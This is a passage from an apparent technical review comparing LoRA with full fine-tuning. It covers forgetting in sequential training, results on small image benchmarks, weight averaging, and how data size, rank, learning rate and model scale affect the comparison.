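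Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA on all three tests, and its lead was larger on WildJailbreak than in distribution. If feature distortion had done serious harm, full fine-tuning should have fallen behind on at least some of these tests. Better tuning might also help LoRA here, so the table is not good evidence that full fine-tuning is more robust. Both methods did worse on WildJailbreak than a model with eight billion weights that was prompted but not fine-tuned, which scored 73% to 78%.

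### Learning several tasks in a row

Sequential training seems to provide the strongest case for LoRA. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT-base on the language tasks RTE, MRPC, CoLA and SST-2, in that order. After the last task, accuracy on the first three had fallen by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. However, full fine-tuning still had the higher average accuracy across all four tasks, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

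Adding back the accuracy lost to forgetting gives the average accuracy right after the model learned each task. This is about 79% for full fine-tuning (64.5 + (3 × 19.9)/4) and about 60% for LoRA. A model that always gives the most common answer scores roughly 53%, 68%, 69% and 51% on these tasks, which also averages 60%. The LoRA models may therefore have learned very little, and so had little to forget.

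The learning rate is the likely reason. Pandey used 0.00002 for both methods, which is normal for full fine-tuning but perhaps a tenth of what LoRA needs. An extension to six tasks is consistent with this explanation. With LoRA, accuracy on MRPC, the paraphrase test, fell by 36 to 38 points, and a model would lose about 37 points by switching from always giving the more common answer to always giving the other.

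Pandey's explanation is that freezing most of the network preserves features that several tasks share. In further tests, training only the last layer and the head led to 13.2 points of forgetting, and training little more than the head led to 3.1 points. But these tests don't report the accuracy each version reached, so the lower forgetting could reflect either better protection or less learning. Elastic weight consolidation, which trains every weight, had 15.5 points of forgetting and still reached the best final accuracy, 67.0%.

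### Small image datasets and averaged weights

Parameter-efficient methods have beaten full fine-tuning more clearly on small image datasets. In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues tuned 14 parameter-efficient methods on VTAB-1K, which has 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each. They started from a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

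| Task | Linear probing (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 78.1 | 62.4 | 85.7 |
| Sun397, scenes | 53.2 | 36.8 | 55.5 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 41.5 | 88.9 | 88.5 |
| dSprites, position of a shape | 16.2 | 68.5 | 86.6 |
| Average over the benchmark | 61.9 | 70.0 | 76.5 |

On CIFAR-100 and Sun397, the pre-trained features were already good, and full fine-tuning did worse than keeping them fixed, while LoRA did better. On the house-number images, the features had to change a lot, and LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning. Almost all the parameter-efficient methods averaged between 74% and 78%, including one that trained only about 100,000 weights. With so few images, the main benefit probably comes from restricting the changes, and how they are restricted matters less.

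A lack of data only partly explains why full fine-tuning can do worse than parameter-efficient methods. With much larger training sets, full fine-tuning caught up on tasks where it had already beaten probing, such as house-number recognition. On tasks where it had lost to probing, the parameter-efficient methods could still do better, which suggests that full fine-tuning discards useful pre-trained features even when data is plentiful.

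They also fine-tuned a CLIP model on 100 images from each ImageNet class and tested it on four shifted versions of ImageNet. Parameter-efficient methods kept more of CLIP's accuracy on the shifted images than full fine-tuning did. But when each fine-tuned model's weights were averaged with the base model's, full fine-tuning did better than parameter-efficient methods, both on ImageNet and on the shifted images.

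This is another case where comparing whole curves leads to a different conclusion from comparing single points. Each choice of weights in the average gives a different balance between old and new abilities, and full fine-tuning offered the better range of trade-offs even though its unaveraged model was less robust. But averaging doesn't always undo the damage from full fine-tuning. On ImageNet-RIB, it recovered less than half of the loss in a CLIP model trained with harsher settings, and LoRA could collapse there too.

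### Conditions that favour each method

The amount of training data is the most reliable guide to choosing between full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods. With a thousand images, restricting changes to the model helps. With a few thousand to a few hundred thousand written examples, LoRA can usually learn about as much as full fine-tuning. With billions of tokens, full fine-tuning learns more.

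Distance from the pre-training data also matters, but it is harder to measure. Biderman and colleagues suggest that code is further from Llama-2's pre-training data than maths problems in English are. On the maths instructions, LoRA at rank 64 scored 62.4%, close to full fine-tuning's 64.2%, but on code it fell well short. On a broad mix of conversations and language tasks, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning. These comparisons also differ in the amount and style of the data, so they can't isolate the effect of distance.

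A higher rank lets LoRA learn more, up to a point that depends on the data. O'Neill and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on datasets of only 5,000 examples. The loss was 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher at rank 8 than at rank 64, and going from 64 to 128 changed it by less than 0.001. Biderman and colleagues found that after long training on raw code, capturing 90% of the variation in a full fine-tuning update took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA normally uses. A low-rank solution might still exist that full fine-tuning doesn't find, so the task may not require such a high rank.

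In the Biderman experiments, models trained with higher ranks also forgot more, so developers can use rank to trade learning against forgetting. In the GPT-2 experiments of Liu and colleagues, however, a higher rank generally improved the whole trade-off curve, so lowering the learning rate looks like a better way to protect a model than lowering the rank.

How carefully each method is tuned can decide a close comparison. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 64 papers that propose improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 reported results at one fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate for ordinary LoRA and nine of these variants, all ten reached accuracies within one or two points of one another. Variants that start training where the loss is sharper needed lower rates, as the theory of sharpness predicts. A single rate would therefore have favoured some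 methods for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Even after careful tuning, methods with similar accuracy on a new task can forget different amounts. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, tuned six parameter-efficient methods on maths, code and image generation. The methods' new-task scores were often close, but ordinary LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, while PiSSA, a variant that trains the strongest directions of each weight matrix, often forgot more. However, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates, where it adds many intruder dimensions.

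### Whether LoRA's advantage grows with model size

None of these studies shows that LoRA gains an advantage over full fine-tuning as models get larger. Biderman and colleagues used a single model size and left the question to future work. The best evidence comes from O'Neill and colleagues, whose models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. LoRA did slightly worse than full fine-tuning at every size, and the average gap shrank from 0.008 nats in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. Both gaps change the probability of a typical token by less than 1%.

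Larger models were less tolerant of high learning rates under LoRA too. At a rate of 0.003, three times the best one, the unstable runs were mostly from larger models, and none of the 16 Llama-3.1-8B runs improved on its starting loss. The collapse of a large model during fine-tuning is therefore not, on its own, evidence against full fine-tuning.

Using the same learning rate for all model sizes could also make LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning appear to grow with size. In the protein models that Zeisler and colleagues tested, larger models tended to need lower rates for full fine-tuning but not for QLoRA. Results from O'Neill and colleagues suggest that this effect is weak in language models. In their Qwen3 models, the best rate for full fine-tuning fell by only about 17% for each doubling of the network's width, and the data are also consistent with no fall.

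There is much less evidence on how model size affects forgetting. LoRA's advantage disappeared in the larger model in the PaLM 2 comparison, but that study had no trade-off curves. Researchers would need to sweep learning rates for both methods at several model sizes, and measure old and new abilities each time, to settle the question.
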